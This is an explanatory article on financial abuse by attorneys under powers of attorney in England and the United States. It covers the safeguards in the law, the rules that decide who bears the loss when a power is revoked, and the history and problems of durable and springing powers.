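# Financial abuse under powers of attorney and the safeguards built against it

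## What a power of attorney does and how it can be abused

A power of attorney is a document by which one person, the principal, authorises another, the attorney, to act for them, most often in dealings with money and property. The attorney need not be a lawyer and is often a spouse or an adult child. In English law the principal is the "donor", and in American statutes the attorney is the "agent" or "attorney-in-fact". The document allows third parties such as a bank, a pension provider or the buyer of a house to deal with the attorney as though they were dealing with the principal.

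An attorney's authority is wide unless the donor limits it. Under the *Mental Capacity Act Code of Practice*, the official guidance for England and Wales, an attorney's decisions are as valid as the donor's own. An attorney with unrestricted financial powers can sell the donor's house, open and close accounts, invest savings, collect pensions and pay for a care home. The Office of the Public Guardian (OPG) registers powers of attorney in England and Wales and investigates concerns about attorneys. Its guidance, *Supporting customers who may not be able to make their own decisions* (2025), advises banks and utilities to treat the attorney as they would treat the customer, once they have checked that the document is genuine.

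People mostly sign powers of attorney for ordinary reasons. The National Clearinghouse on Abuse in Later Life's *Powers of Attorney* (2025), an American guide for people who support older victims of abuse, describes typical cases: a retiree about to spend months abroad, someone whose arthritis makes it hard to write cheques, and someone in the early stages of dementia. *Exploring financial abuse as a feature of family life*, a study of English court cases, reports that the Office of the Public Guardian (OPG) registered 395,000 powers in 2014/15, a third more than the year before. There is no reliable count of how many are abused.

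In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 governs decisions made on behalf of people who cannot make them themselves. It created the lasting power of attorney (LPA), the form in use there since 2007. In the United States, the law varies by state, and the common reference point is the *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006), a model statute that the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws (NCCUSL) drafted for states to adopt.

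### Scope and duration

A general power of attorney covers all or nearly all of the principal's finances, while a limited one covers only a stated task or period, such as the sale of a house while its owner is overseas.

Powers of attorney also differ in whether they outlast the principal's mental capacity. An ordinary power ends when the principal loses capacity, while a durable power continues. Every power in England and Wales was ordinary until the Enduring Powers of Attorney Act 1985. According to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes*, an LPA is valid only if it includes authority to act after the donor has lost capacity. The American model act makes every power durable unless the document provides otherwise, because its drafters assumed that most principals want a durable power to help them avoid guardianship. A power under the model act also doesn't expire with age, so unless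 the document sets an end date, an attorney can still use it twenty years after it was signed.

### Capacity and fiduciary duty

In English law, mental capacity is specific to a particular decision at a particular time. A person lacks capacity if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision. Being unable to do any one of these is enough. The law presumes capacity, and an unwise choice alone does not rebut that presumption.

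Someone can have capacity for one matter and lack it for another. In the Office of the Public Guardian's example for bank staff, a man has made an LPA that his attorneys can use only after he loses capacity. His wife asks to take over his accounts and sends a doctor's letter saying that he could not decide about an operation. The bank refuses because the letter does not show whether he can manage money. NCCUSL's model act defines incapacity more broadly, as an inability to manage property or business affairs because of an impairment or because the person is missing, in prison or unable to return to the United States.

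A principal needs mental capacity to sign a valid power of attorney, so they must sign it before they lose that capacity. They also need capacity to revoke it.

An attorney owes a fiduciary duty to the person who granted the power, which is a legal duty to act loyally for that person and not to profit from the role without permission. In England, attorneys must avoid conflicts of interest and may take no personal benefit apart from permitted gifts, even if the donor loses nothing. Under the American model act, the principal cannot waive the attorney's duties to act in good faith, stay within the authority granted, and follow the principal's known reasonable expectations or, where those are not known, the principal's best interest. Loyalty and record-keeping are default duties, which the document can change. The model act also departs from the older common law by providing that an attorney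 who acts with care for the principal's best interest is not liable merely because he also benefits. This rule suits a daughter who lives in the house she maintains with her mother's money, but a self-interested attorney can also invoke it.

### Joint accounts, trusts and court appointments

Adding a child to a parent's bank account, which can look like a simpler alternative to a power of attorney, generally makes the child an owner as well as a helper. The child gains a right to withdraw money and often a right to whatever is left when the parent dies. In a trust, the trustee takes legal title to whatever the owner transfers and must manage it for the beneficiaries. Under a power of attorney, the principal keeps title to the money and can go on using the account alongside the attorney. Keilitz, Hannaford-Agor and Hann (2013), in *Addressing Power of Attorney Abuse*, a study for the US National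 Center for State Courts, caution that an attorney's duty is not necessarily the same as a trustee's.

If someone loses capacity without having signed a power of attorney, a court may have to step in. In England and Wales, the Court of Protection, which decides matters for people who lack capacity, can appoint a deputy, whom the OPG supervises. American courts appoint a guardian or conservator, whose title and duties vary by state. The court chooses that person, whereas a principal chooses an attorney privately, usually with no official present. The experts whom Keilitz and her colleagues interviewed considered guardianship costlier, more intrusive and more cumbersome than a power of attorney, and they wanted any reform to keep powers of attorney cheap and easy to use, a preference that has shaped most of the safeguards since.

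### Why supervision fails

With an ordinary power, the main safeguard is the principal, who can read the bank statement, ask about a £900 withdrawal and cancel the power if the answer is poor. She needs mental capacity to do each of these things. Under the old rule, a power ended when the principal lost capacity. This was hard on families, who lost their authority just when they needed it, but it limited how long an attorney could lawfully act for someone unable to check. A durable power removes that limit because it continues after the principal loses capacity, and it is most useful when she can no longer supervise the attorney.

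A 2014 Court of Protection case illustrates how complete the loss can be. During an investigation, the Public Guardian sent a visitor to a woman known as AB, who had signed an enduring power, the predecessor of the LPA. AB did not appear to know she had signed it, and she thought she still had her flat. The visitor concluded that she lacked the capacity to revoke or suspend the power.

When a principal loses capacity, nobody automatically takes over supervising the attorney. Keilitz and colleagues found no routine oversight of attorneys in the United States unless the document itself requires an accounting. Under the model act, an attorney must disclose transactions if ordered to by a court or asked by the principal, a guardian or other fiduciary, a protective agency or, after the principal's death, the estate's representative. A worried son who is none of these has to go to court. Banks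 are better placed to notice abuse, but the act generally requires third parties to accept a properly acknowledged power and, in exchange, frees them from having to investigate the attorney. *Power of Attorney Abuse* (2009), from Pennsylvania Fiduciary Litigation, summarises a report by the research institute of AARP, the American association for older people. The report counted the lack of outside oversight after incapacity among the instrument's inherent problems, along with the attorney's broad control and vague duties.

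### The main kinds of misuse

Theft is the easiest form of abuse to recognise. In the Court of Protection case *The Public Guardian v C*, an elderly woman, Miss Buckley, had made her niece her sole attorney. According to Law Journals' case summary, *Re Buckley*, the OPG's investigation found that at least £87,682.53 of Miss Buckley's money had gone into a reptile-breeding business and that the niece had misappropriated another £43,317.47. These sums total £131,000, nearly half the sale price of Miss Buckley's house.

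Gifts that attorneys make to themselves are harder to judge, because some are lawful. An English attorney may give modest presents on customary occasions to people connected with the donor, including the attorney, if the donor can afford them. An attorney could take a £50 birthday present from a well-off aunt's account, but would need the court's approval to take £20,000, even if they believed she would have wanted to give it. The American model act, by contrast, allows no gifts unless the document expressly grants the power to make them.

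Mixing the donor's money with the attorney's may cause no loss at first. Suppose a daughter has her father's pension paid into her own current account and shops for both households from it. After two years, nobody can tell whose money bought what. Attorneys in England must therefore usually keep the two separate, with some allowance for couples who already shared an account.

Someone holding a power of attorney can take wealth from its owner by selling property below its value, without making a suspicious withdrawal. If a nephew sells his aunt's £300,000 house to a business partner for £200,000, her bank sees only a large deposit. Vincenti and Ehmke (2021), in *Abuse of Power of Attorney*, report a similar case from interviews with American families. A man sold his father-in-law's truck, car, camper, tractor and hay wagons. He had a record of only one payment, a cheque, and sold the rest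 for cash without receipts, so the family could not compare the prices with what the items were worth.

Changing a beneficiary changes who receives the principal's life insurance, retirement account or savings balance at death. The principal may lose no money while alive, so there are no unpaid bills to draw attention to the change. In a related case, a daughter who was co-attorney with her sibling had their mother sign papers for a savings account while the mother was in hospital. The daughter and her husband turned out to be joint owners, entitled to the balance when the mother died. Because the mother had signed for the account herself, a limit on the attorney's powers, such as the model act's requirement of express authority to change a beneficiary, would not have stopped it.

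Finally, an attorney may fail to pay the person's bills. For example, a nursing home may sue a resident who had always paid on time, then learn that her son, acting as her attorney, controls her account. He may have spent the money, be saving it for his inheritance, or not have opened the post. Keilitz and her colleagues suggest that judges in such debt cases ask who controls the money and what has happened to it.

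### Theft, ignorance and poor records

Much of what looks like abuse may be muddle. *How to be an attorney*, the Office of the Public Guardian's guide, says that any adult who has mental capacity and is not bankrupt can serve as a financial attorney. The role requires no training. Keilitz and her colleagues point out that relatives often continue the principal's habits of giving grandchildren birthday money or donating regularly to charity, and that judges may hold attorneys to stricter limits than the attorneys had understood.

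Sincere people can exceed their authority even under supervision. In the Court of Protection's *MJ and JM v The Public Guardian*, two deputies had given away some of a woman's money. They described weekly visits to her, outings and care for the family grave, and wrote, "We do not take our duties lightly." They also recalled a letter that followed a meeting with an official from the Office of the Public Guardian and said, in effect, that they were coping well. The same official had recommended that they ask the court to approve the gifts retrospectively.

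What a safeguard can achieve depends on whether the attorney is honest. Clear guidance, or a list of duties that the attorney signs, can stop an honest person from making an improper gift. It will do little to deter someone who intends to steal, though it makes it harder to plead ignorance afterwards. Missing paperwork and frequent cash withdrawals are often signs of self-dealing, but a careless son who pays the cleaner and the gardener in cash leaves much the same trail, and he cannot clear himself without records. Heavy monitoring can frighten off relatives who would have done the job well, and the alternative is then a court appointment.

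Vincenti and Ehmke describe fraud as needing pressure, opportunity and rationalisation. Rationalisation can gradually lead a decent attorney into abuse, as they justify taking petrol money, then wages, then an advance on the inheritance. Miss Buckley's niece denied any wrongdoing.

### Where a safeguard can act

A power of attorney goes through fairly predictable stages, and the law, a bank or a relative can intervene at six points.

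| Point | What a safeguard can do there | What tends to get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Signing | Check that the principal understands the document and is acting freely; limit gifts or sales in its wording | An attorney who turns dishonest years later |
| Activation | Require registration, or proof of incapacity, before the attorney can act | Whatever the attorney does afterwards |
| Use | Let a bank question a payment, or make two attorneys agree to it | Small transactions that look like household spending |
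| Review | Put the accounts in front of someone other than the attorney | Losses that predate the review; false records |
| Ending | Let the principal or a court cancel the authority and tell those who rely on it | Dealings with anyone who has not heard |
| Redress | Order repayment, or prosecute | Money that the attorney has already spent |

Checks at signing and activation are inexpensive and can cover everyone, but they take place before the attorney has done anything wrong. Miss Buckley signed her LPA in September 2010, and the OPG registered it on 17 January 2011. Her house was sold that April. The OPG received its first complaint about the niece in April 2012, and the court suspended the power that October, 21 months after registration.

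## Revoking a power when third parties still rely on it, from the 1870s

A principal can revoke a power of attorney quickly, but the document looks the same afterwards. The attorney may still hold it, and a bank may have a copy on file, so a cashier looking at either cannot tell that the authority has ended. The same problem arises when a power ends by itself, for instance because the principal has died. If the attorney then withdraws and spends £5,000, either the bank or the principal (or their estate) bears the loss unless someone can recover the money from the attorney.

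English courts dealt with this problem early on, in disputes about people who had become insane. At that time, no power of attorney could continue after the person who granted it lost mental capacity.

### Drew v Nunn and apparent authority

Mr Nunn, who owned land in Ireland, led a trader to believe that his wife could order goods on his credit. He later fell ill, transferred his whole income to her, let her draw on his bank account, and then became insane. While he was in an asylum, she ordered boots and shoes from the trader and did not pay. When he took charge of his affairs again, he found debts of about £2,700, according to *Lord Justice Bramwell on Uncontrollable Impulse*, a note published in 1879. The trader sued him for the boots and shoes. A butcher also sued him, and the Court of Appeal heard that case a day after the trader's, according to *The Liability of a Husband for Debts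 Contracted by His Wife*.

In *Drew v Nunn* (1879) all three appeal judges held Mr Nunn liable to the trader, but for different reasons. Lord Justice Brett thought that Mr Nunn's insanity had ended his wife's authority, but still held him liable on the principle that when one of two innocent people must suffer, the loss should fall on the one whose representation caused it. Lord Justice Cotton did not decide whether the authority had ended, but thought Mr Nunn was bound by whatever his wife ordered until the trader had notice of the insanity. Lord Justice Bramwell thought that insanity short of dementia did not end her authority.

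The doctrine behind the result is now called apparent authority. A principal who leads someone to believe that a representative may act for him can be held to the representative's acts until that person learns otherwise, even if the real authority has ended. Higgins, in *The Effect of Insanity on Agency Transactions*, gives the example of a collector who tells an auction house that a friend will bid for a table on his behalf. The collector changes his mind and writes to the friend, but not to the auction house. The friend bids anyway and wins the table for £40, which the collector has to pay.

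The collector could have written a second letter, but Mr Nunn was in an asylum and could hardly have warned his suppliers. Under Brett's principle, he still bore the loss.

### Yonge v Toynbee and the attorney's liability

Thirty years later the Court of Appeal considered the representative's own liability. Toynbee, facing a defamation claim, had instructed a firm of solicitors and told the other side so in writing. He became insane before the claim was issued. His solicitors, unaware of this, accepted the papers and filed a defence. When they found out, they told the claimant's solicitors, who asked the court to strike out the defence and make the firm pay the wasted costs personally.

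Two lower decisions refused the costs order, but the Court of Appeal granted it in *Yonge v Toynbee* (1910). Two of the judges held that the firm's authority ended when its client became insane, whether or not the firm knew. They applied a rule from *Collen v Wright* (1857), under which anyone who claims to act for another implicitly promises that they have authority to do so. Lawyers call this promise a warranty of authority, and an honest mistake is no defence to breaking it. The third judge, Vaughan Williams, agreed "reluctantly, and not without doubt". A 2005 judgment quoted in 33 Bedford Row's *Solicitor issuing claim without authority (Collatory Case)* still treats the ruling as the basis for making solicitors pay costs in this way.

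The two decisions are hard to reconcile. In one, the insane man had to pay because the trader did not know of his condition, but in the other the representative had to pay even though the opposing party did not know either. Some textbooks explained the difference by saying that Mr Nunn had held out his wife as authorised, but Higgins objects that Toynbee had done the same for his solicitors, and in writing. Higgins's own explanation is better. A contract made by an insane person was binding unless the other party knew of the insanity, but an insane person could not conduct a lawsuit without a court-appointed guardian. A representative could therefore still make contracts for him but not conduct his lawsuit.

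Under the 1910 rule, a daughter acting as her father's attorney who ordered a boiler for him on Friday, unaware that he had lost capacity on Thursday, risked being liable to the supplier herself.

### The reliance rule in the 1971 Act

Parliament dealt with both problems in section 5 of the Powers of Attorney Act 1971, which still governs revoked powers in England and Wales. Its main steps are these:

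1. An attorney who acts without knowing that the power has been revoked is not liable, to the principal or anyone else, because of the revocation.
2. If the person dealing with the attorney does not know either, the transaction is as valid in that person's favour as if the power still existed.
3. Knowing of an event that ends the power, such as the principal's death, counts as knowing of the revocation.
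4. A later buyer gets extra protection. Suppose an attorney sells a house to Ms Ali after the power has ended, and she sells it to the Browns. They cannot know what Ms Ali knew. The law conclusively presumes that she was unaware if the attorney's sale to her was completed within twelve months of the power coming into operation. It does the same if she makes a formal declaration to that effect no later than three months after the Browns complete their purchase.

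The first step protects only against liability caused by the revocation. An attorney who spends the donor's money on himself has broken his duties even if he honestly believes the power is still in force.

Section 5 assumes that the power was once valid. In *McLaughlin v Daily Telegraph* (1904), which Higgins also discusses, a wife had sold her insane husband's shares under a power that was void from the start, and the High Court of Australia ordered the companies to put him back on their registers. By contrast, section 14 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005 protects people who deal with an attorney under a document that the OPG registered but that never created a valid lasting power of attorney (LPA). The protection doesn't apply if they know of the defect, or of something that would have ended the attorney's authority had the LPA been valid.

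### Termination and reliance in the American model act

Section 110 of NCCUSL's model act lists the events that end a power or an attorney's authority, including the principal's death, revocation, and the attorney's death, incapacity or resignation. Under the section, none of these takes effect against an attorney or third party who acts in good faith without "actual knowledge" of it, and what they do binds the principal and, if she has died, those who inherit from her. Signing a new power does not cancel an old one unless the new document says so, so a principal may wrongly think that she has replaced her attorney.

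Section 119 goes further for a power that appears to have been signed before a notary. Someone who accepts it in good faith, without actually knowing of a problem, may treat it as valid even if the signature is forged, the power has ended or the attorney is exceeding his authority. They may also ask the attorney to certify facts under penalty of perjury and rely on the answer without checking it. A bank counts as unaware of a problem if the employee handling the transaction is unaware of it.

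Recovering the original document does not help much either, because under the act a photocopy or electronic copy generally has the same effect.

The English and American rules allocate the loss in much the same way. The table covers cases in which the attorney withdrew money and did not use it for the principal.

| Who knew that the power had ended | Can the bank treat the payment as valid? | Who bears the loss |
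|---|---|---|
| Neither | Yes | The principal, unless she recovers it from the attorney for misusing the money |
| Attorney only | Yes | The principal, unless she recovers it from the attorney |
| Bank only | No | The bank in the first instance |
| Both | No | The bank or the attorney, whichever the principal pursues |

### How a donor revokes an LPA today

To revoke an LPA, a donor who still has capacity signs a deed of revocation in front of a witness and sends it to the OPG with the original LPA. The deed names the LPA and the attorneys, and the government's guide, *Make, register or end a lasting power of attorney*, supplies the wording. To remove one attorney and keep the others, the donor uses a partial deed, but to add an attorney she has to end the LPA and make a new one.

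The Lasting Powers of Attorney, Enduring Powers of Attorney and Public Guardian Regulations 2007 require a donor who revokes a lasting power of attorney (LPA) to notify the Office of the Public Guardian (OPG) and every attorney. The OPG may ask for more information. It must cancel the registration, and tell the donor and the attorneys, once it is satisfied that she has taken the steps the law requires. The regulation does not mention banks, but the official guidance *Use or cancel an enduring power of attorney* tells donors cancelling an unregistered enduring power to inform "any relevant banks and financial providers". Someone revoking an LPA would be wise to do the same.

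An LPA can also end with no deed at all:

- The donor's death ends it, and her bankruptcy ends it for property and money.
- An attorney's authority ends if he dies or loses capacity. Under an LPA for property and money, it also ends if he becomes bankrupt or subject to a debt relief order.
- Divorce, or the end of a civil partnership, removes a spouse or partner as attorney unless the LPA says otherwise.
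- If attorneys must act jointly and one of them stops, the others must stop too unless the document lets them continue.

A replacement attorney, or a co-attorney entitled to act alone, can keep the LPA in force after one attorney stops acting. Under the American model act, a spouse's authority ends when either spouse files for divorce, while in England it lasts until the marriage is dissolved. An English donor who is going through a hostile separation and still has capacity should therefore revoke the power rather than wait for the divorce.

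### When capacity to revoke is disputed

Some donors try to revoke when their capacity is already in doubt. In *SAD v SED* (2017), a woman with bipolar disorder had made an LPA in April 2014 appointing her mother and two daughters. Kings Chambers' *Francesca P Gardner in the first post Mental Capacity Act 2005 case* explains that she wanted to protect her finances during hypomanic phases, periods of elevated mood that could impair her judgment. In September 2015 she signed a deed of revocation drawn up by a solicitor she had not used before. The OPG cancelled the registration, and the daughters went to court that December, arguing that she had lacked capacity to revoke.

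The court asked whether she understood who her attorneys were, what authority they had, why she needed or wanted to end the LPA, and the foreseeable consequences of ending it. Kingsley Napley (2022) adds that the judge thought it might also be appropriate to ask whether she could weigh her original reasons for choosing those attorneys, but warned against setting the test too high. That question matters in a case like this because the LPA was meant for the periods when she might want to revoke it. According to Law Journals, the court declined to reinstate the LPA and appointed a company as her deputy.

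*Furley Page LLP v KFL* (Costs Judge Whalan, 2025), a later dispute about legal fees, describes an elderly barrister's case that raises a different worry. The barrister had appointed two former colleagues as his attorneys in 2009 and was diagnosed with dementia in August 2020. Late that year the colleagues learned that he had revoked their appointment in favour of a nephew and niece. An assessor hired by a solicitors' firm reported that he had capacity to revoke. A psychiatrist instructed by the colleagues agreed that he had capacity if supported, but had "serious concerns" about how easily others could influence him. In January 2021 a High Court judge ordered the OPG to stop processing the revocation and the new LPA. The parties agreed on a deputy in May, and by June the experts on both sides agreed that he lacked capacity.

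A donor can understand a revocation without choosing it freely, and a revocation can remove an honest attorney as easily as a dishonest one. During a dispute, the donor may tell the bank that she has dismissed her son as her attorney, while he says she lacked the capacity to do so. If she had capacity, the bank now knows of the revocation and pays him at its own risk. If she lacked it, he is still her attorney, and she may depend on him to pay her care-home fees.

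A court can suspend attorneys while the donor's capacity is in doubt. In a case summarised in Counsel's *Re YW*, the evidence on capacity was mixed, so the Court of Protection suspended the donor's attorneys and made her daughter interim deputy until a specialist could assess the donor. A donor who has capacity can decide for herself whether to revoke the power, but if she lacks it, the court can revoke an LPA only on proof of wrongdoing, as 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Report* (2025) sets out.

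The older enduring powers avoid some of this uncertainty. Once an enduring power is registered, the donor's revocation has no effect until the court confirms it, and a bank that knows only of the unconfirmed revocation can go on paying the attorney. The bank therefore does not have to judge the donor's capacity, but even a capable donor has to wait for the court before she can dismiss an attorney who is stealing from her.

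### A revocation on Monday and a withdrawal on Wednesday

Suppose Margaret, who has capacity, has accounts at three banks, and her nephew Paul deals with all three under an LPA. On Monday 2 November 2026 she signs a valid deed of revocation, posts it to the OPG with the original LPA, and writes to Paul. She telephones Bank A but forgets about Banks B and C.

On Wednesday 4 November Paul withdraws £6,000 from Bank B. The bank does not know of the revocation, so under section 5 the payment is valid and Margaret cannot make the bank refund her. Even if the bank had used an online access code to check the LPA's status, it might not have learned of the revocation, because the OPG may not yet have opened her envelope.

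Her claim against Paul depends on what he knew and what he did with the money. If her letter reached him on Tuesday, he knew he had no authority, and he owes her the £6,000. If the letter was still in the post and he used the money to pay her roofer, the revocation alone does not make him liable, and she has had the benefit of the money. If he bought himself a motorbike before the letter arrived, he is liable for breaking his duties as attorney.

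Suppose Paul had gone to Bank A instead. Margaret had called that bank on Monday, so it could not claim the protection given to people who do not know of the revocation, and she would have a good case for a refund. Under the American model act, however, she might well lose, because section 119 would treat Bank A as unaware if the employee who took her call had not passed the message on and the cashier paid Paul on Wednesday in good faith under a notarised power.

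### Who should bear the loss

The usual argument for protecting third parties is that nobody would accept a power of attorney otherwise. A bank cannot discover a revocation that the principal has kept to herself, and if it carried the risk, it might ring her before every withdrawal or insist on a court appointment. One lesson in Whitton (2007), by the law professor who served as the model act's reporter, is that a power is only as effective as third parties' willingness to accept it. In its commentary, NCCUSL acknowledges that the act places the risk of an invalid power on the principal for this reason, and cites a 2002 survey in which 63% of respondents reported occasional difficulty in getting powers accepted and 17% reported frequent difficulty.

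Those figures show that refusals were common, but not that legal protection prevents them. A 1979 uniform act already protected people who relied in good faith on a power without knowing it had ended. The 2006 act widened that protection and also gave states penalties for unreasonable refusal, which suggests its drafters did not expect protection alone to be enough.

The rule places a modest burden on a principal who revokes the power herself. She must have capacity to revoke it, so she can usually write to her banks as well, and three letters would have saved Margaret £6,000. The rule is harder to justify when a power ends for some other reason. A bankrupt son may know that he can no longer act for his mother, but if she has dementia she cannot warn the bank, and she may be left with a claim against a man who has no money.

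Courts apply a stricter test when someone contracts directly with a person who lacks capacity. Whalan, following the Supreme Court, held that such a contract can be set aside if the other side should have known of the incapacity, even if it did not. A similar test for powers of attorney would shift some losses to banks that overlooked a plain warning, but it would also give banks a reason to question honest attorneys more often. The model act's employee rule is harder to defend than its general protection for people who do not know. Margaret did tell Bank A, and the bank was far better placed than she was to make sure its cashiers knew.

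## Durable and springing powers in the United States, from the 1950s

American courts followed the English rule that a power of attorney ended when the principal lost capacity. Boxx (2001), in *The Durable Power of Attorney's Place in the Family of Fiduciary Relationships*, traces the rule to the assumptions that an attorney acts at the principal's direction and that the principal can dismiss him at any time. Someone who has lost capacity can neither direct nor dismiss an attorney. A New Hampshire court held as early as 1839 that a principal's insanity revoked the attorney's authority.

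The rule left families with poor alternatives. In 1960, a son who wanted to pay his widowed mother's bills after she had a stroke could ask a court to make him her guardian, but this was slow and expensive. A 1972 article subtitled "If You're Going to Become Incompetent, You'd Better Be Rich" put the cost of the proceeding at $10,000 or more. He could collect her Social Security as her representative, but that gave him no authority over her house or savings. Making him a joint owner of her savings account might have cut his sisters out of the balance when she died. Rich people had a better option, a trust set up and funded in advance. According to Dessin (1996), in *Acting as Agent Under a Financial Durable Power of Attorney*, estate planning lawyers created the durable power partly because most people could not afford such a trust.

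### From Virginia's statute to a national model

In 1954, Virginia became the first state to let an attorney continue acting after the principal's incapacity if the document provided for this. Hook and Johnson (2009), in *The Virginia Uniform Power of Attorney Act*, quote the Virginia code as it stood more than fifty years later: the authority "shall not terminate on disability of the principal".

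Other states took little notice until lawyers began to worry about elderly people who were neither fully capable nor plainly incapable. One paper presented to the American Bar Association was titled "The Not-Quite Incompetent Incompetent". NCCUSL set up a committee on the problem in 1957, and in the early 1960s the National Council on the Aging observed that difficulty managing money varied by degree, while the law recognized only full capacity or none.

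NCCUSL responded cautiously in 1964 with the Model Special Power of Attorney for Small Property Interests Act. The drafters had in mind people living on a pension or Social Security. A judge had to approve each power, and the drafters hoped that the judge would know the principal personally. They thought that a durable power over unlimited property would need "extensive safeguards", whose cost would defeat the purpose of a cheap alternative to guardianship.

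Five years later a different NCCUSL committee finished the Uniform Probate Code, a model statute on wills, estates and guardianship. Its drafters based their provision on Virginia's short one and left out the earlier model's involvement of a judge, its limits and its filing requirement. To make a power durable, the principal only had to write that it "shall not be affected by disability of the principal", or use other words showing the same intent. The table, drawn from Boxx's account, compares the two models.

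| | 1964 model act | 1969 Uniform Probate Code |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | A judge approves the document, and the principal signs in front of him | None |
| Disclosure | The document lists the principal's income and the property covered | None |
| Filing | With the court clerk, and in each county where the principal lives or has affected land | None |
| Size | Each state sets a ceiling, and the power ends if the property outgrows it | No ceiling |
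| Accounts | When the authority ends, or earlier if the document or the judge requires them | To a conservator, if a court later appoints one |
| Attorney's liability | Three alternative standards for states to choose from | No standard stated |

The drafters did not explain in the official comments to the 1969 code why they abandoned the earlier safeguards, but their general aim was clearly to keep people out of guardianship courts. Whitton (2007), in *Durable Powers as an Alternative to Guardianship*, notes that the code's introduction described the durable power as an inexpensive form of "senility insurance". The California bar liked the idea but suggested in 1973 that a notary or witnesses might at least impress on the principal how much authority she was giving away.

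States preferred the simpler version. Only five adopted the 1964 act, four of them with ceilings between $3,000 and $60,000, and all but Arkansas later repealed it. By contrast, 33 states had a durable power statute by 1977, and all fifty had one by 1983. The drafters of the 1964 act were right that heavy safeguards would put people off, but the states enacted unlimited durable powers without such safeguards, which the drafters had also warned against.

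The Uniform Durable Power of Attorney Act of 1979 developed the 1969 provisions into a separate model statute. In its later commentary, NCCUSL says the act's main purpose was to provide an inexpensive way to manage property without going to court. The act covered powers that survive incapacity and powers that begin with it. It kept one outside check by letting a later court-appointed conservator revoke the power, as the principal could have. The 2006 model act gave that decision to the court instead, out of respect for the principal's original choice of attorney.

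Whitton defends the lack of supervision on the ground that a capable adult has chosen someone she trusts. She also objects to a proposal that attorneys should report to a court once the principal becomes incapacitated, because someone would have to establish when that had happened, which could lead to the court hearing that the power was meant to avoid. Principals who make incapacity a condition in their own documents face a similar difficulty.

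### Why people want a springing power

A springing power takes effect only when a stated event occurs, usually the principal's incapacity. A healthy woman of 68 may want her son to run her finances if she develops dementia, but see no reason to give him the power to empty her account before then.

British Columbia had allowed durable powers since 1979. In *The Enduring Power of Attorney* (1989), the province's Law Reform Commission reported that an appreciable number of principals wanted the authority to stay inactive while they were well. Its final report recommended a statutory springing power to meet that wish. In Whitton's 2002 survey of American lawyers, 23% of respondents reported that their clients preferred springing powers and 61% that their clients preferred immediate ones, but 89% thought the law should allow springing powers. The figures on clients' preferences are lawyers' impressions,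 and the clients may have been following their lawyers' advice.

The British Columbia commissioners also saw the main weakness of springing powers. They quoted an English law society, which recalled that insanity had once been easy to identify because a person either had been certified or had not. Elderly people now "slowly and imperceptibly deteriorate", and no one can name the day they become incapable. An immediate durable power doesn't require anyone to identify that day, because the attorney can gradually do more as the principal does less.

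### How section 109 of the model act works

Under section 109 of the 2006 model act, a power takes effect when the principal signs it unless she provides otherwise in the document. If she makes it depend on a future event, she may name one or more people to determine in writing that the event has occurred. She can choose a doctor, a friend or even the attorney.

The section sets a default for when the principal has named nobody to decide whether the power should take effect, or the person she named is unable or unwilling to decide. A physician or licensed psychologist can activate the power by certifying in writing that an impairment prevents her from managing her property or business affairs. If she is missing, detained or stranded abroad, a lawyer, judge or appropriate official certifies this instead. For example, a consular officer might certify that she is in a foreign prison.

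The last part of Section 109 makes the person whom the principal named to assess her incapacity her "personal representative" under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the federal law on medical privacy. HIPAA requires doctors to disclose health information to a personal representative as they would to the patient. The assessor can therefore see the principal's records and talk to her doctor, but gains no right to make medical decisions. When the Michigan Legislature adopted the model act in 2023, it kept springing powers but limited this access to what is necessary or convenient for determining incapacity.

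### The doctor's letter

The records provision exists because an attorney may need medical records to prove incapacity before a springing power takes effect, but may have no right to see them until it does. Suppose Robert, a widower, signs a power that will take effect when he becomes incapacitated. He names his daughter Ellen as attorney but no one to decide when he is incapacitated. Four years later he has stopped opening his post and has missed two mortgage payments.

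1. Ellen takes the power to Robert's bank, which asks for evidence that it has come into effect.
2. She asks Robert's doctor for a letter certifying his incapacity.
3. The doctor's office refuses to discuss a patient without his consent or proof that Ellen represents him.
4. The only proof she has is the power of attorney, which has no effect until a doctor writes the letter.

Robert could end this by signing a release, but he either thinks nothing is wrong or no longer understands what the form is for. Section 109 gives access to his records only to an assessor named in the document, and Ellen is not one. If no doctor will help, she has to ask a court for a conservatorship, and Robert will have gained little from his planning.

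Robert could have prevented the problem by naming an assessor and a substitute, or by signing a separate medical release that took effect at once. Neither step guarantees a quick answer. An assessor who can read Robert's file still cannot make him attend a memory test, and a cautious doctor may decline to give an opinion that a bank will rely on. According to WillMaker's consumer guide *When Your Power of Attorney Takes Effect*, getting the determination can take days or weeks, during which nobody may be able to pay the principal's bills.

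Robert also has to decide how independent the assessor should be. If he names Ellen, she can activate the power on the day he needs help, but the condition will not restrain her if she is dishonest. His sister Joan would be a better check on Ellen, though Joan may be ill by then. The model act's protection for banks weakens the check further. Ellen could swear that her father was incapacitated, and a bank that believed her in good faith would not have to ask for a doctor's letter. Another bank might refuse to act without one, even if she was honest.

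### Fluctuating capacity and conflicting opinions

Incapacity can be temporary. A man who is delirious with an infection in March may be managing his own money again in May. Section 109 has a procedure for activating a springing power but none for deactivating it. He can resume running his accounts and can revoke the power, but a bank that has the March letter certifying his incapacity on file may doubt that he is well enough to do either. A lawyer could draft the power to lapse whenever he recovers, but his agent would then need a new letter for every relapse, which would be a heavy burden in an illness such as bipolar disorder.

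Doctors may disagree too, and the default in section 109 requires a finding from only one physician or psychologist. An attorney could consult three and show the bank only the letter that suits him. A principal can guard against this by requiring two doctors to agree, but one hesitant doctor can then keep an honest attorney waiting. If the principal named an assessor, relatives who dispute the assessor's finding have to go to court, because they cannot use the default procedure to get a different one.

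Florida deals with conflicting opinions by specifying which doctor's opinion counts. Under Florida Statutes' *When power of attorney is effective* (2025), a springing power signed before October 2011 takes effect when the principal's primary physician swears that the principal lacks the capacity to manage property, so nobody can shop around for a favourable opinion. But the physician must hold a Florida licence. A woman who has moved in with her son in Georgia and sees a doctor there may therefore have nobody who can activate the power for use at her Florida bank.

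### Alternatives to a springing power

Some lawyers draft an immediate power and keep it in the office safe. The attorney has full legal authority from the day the principal signs, but cannot show anyone the document until the lawyer releases it. Whitton cites an article that calls the lawyer an "escrow agent", and the British Columbia commissioners discussed the same technique. The advantage is that the bank sees an ordinary power in force and has no reason to ask for a medical letter. The lawyer still has to judge when the principal needs help, but can do so informally and reverse the decision if she recovers.

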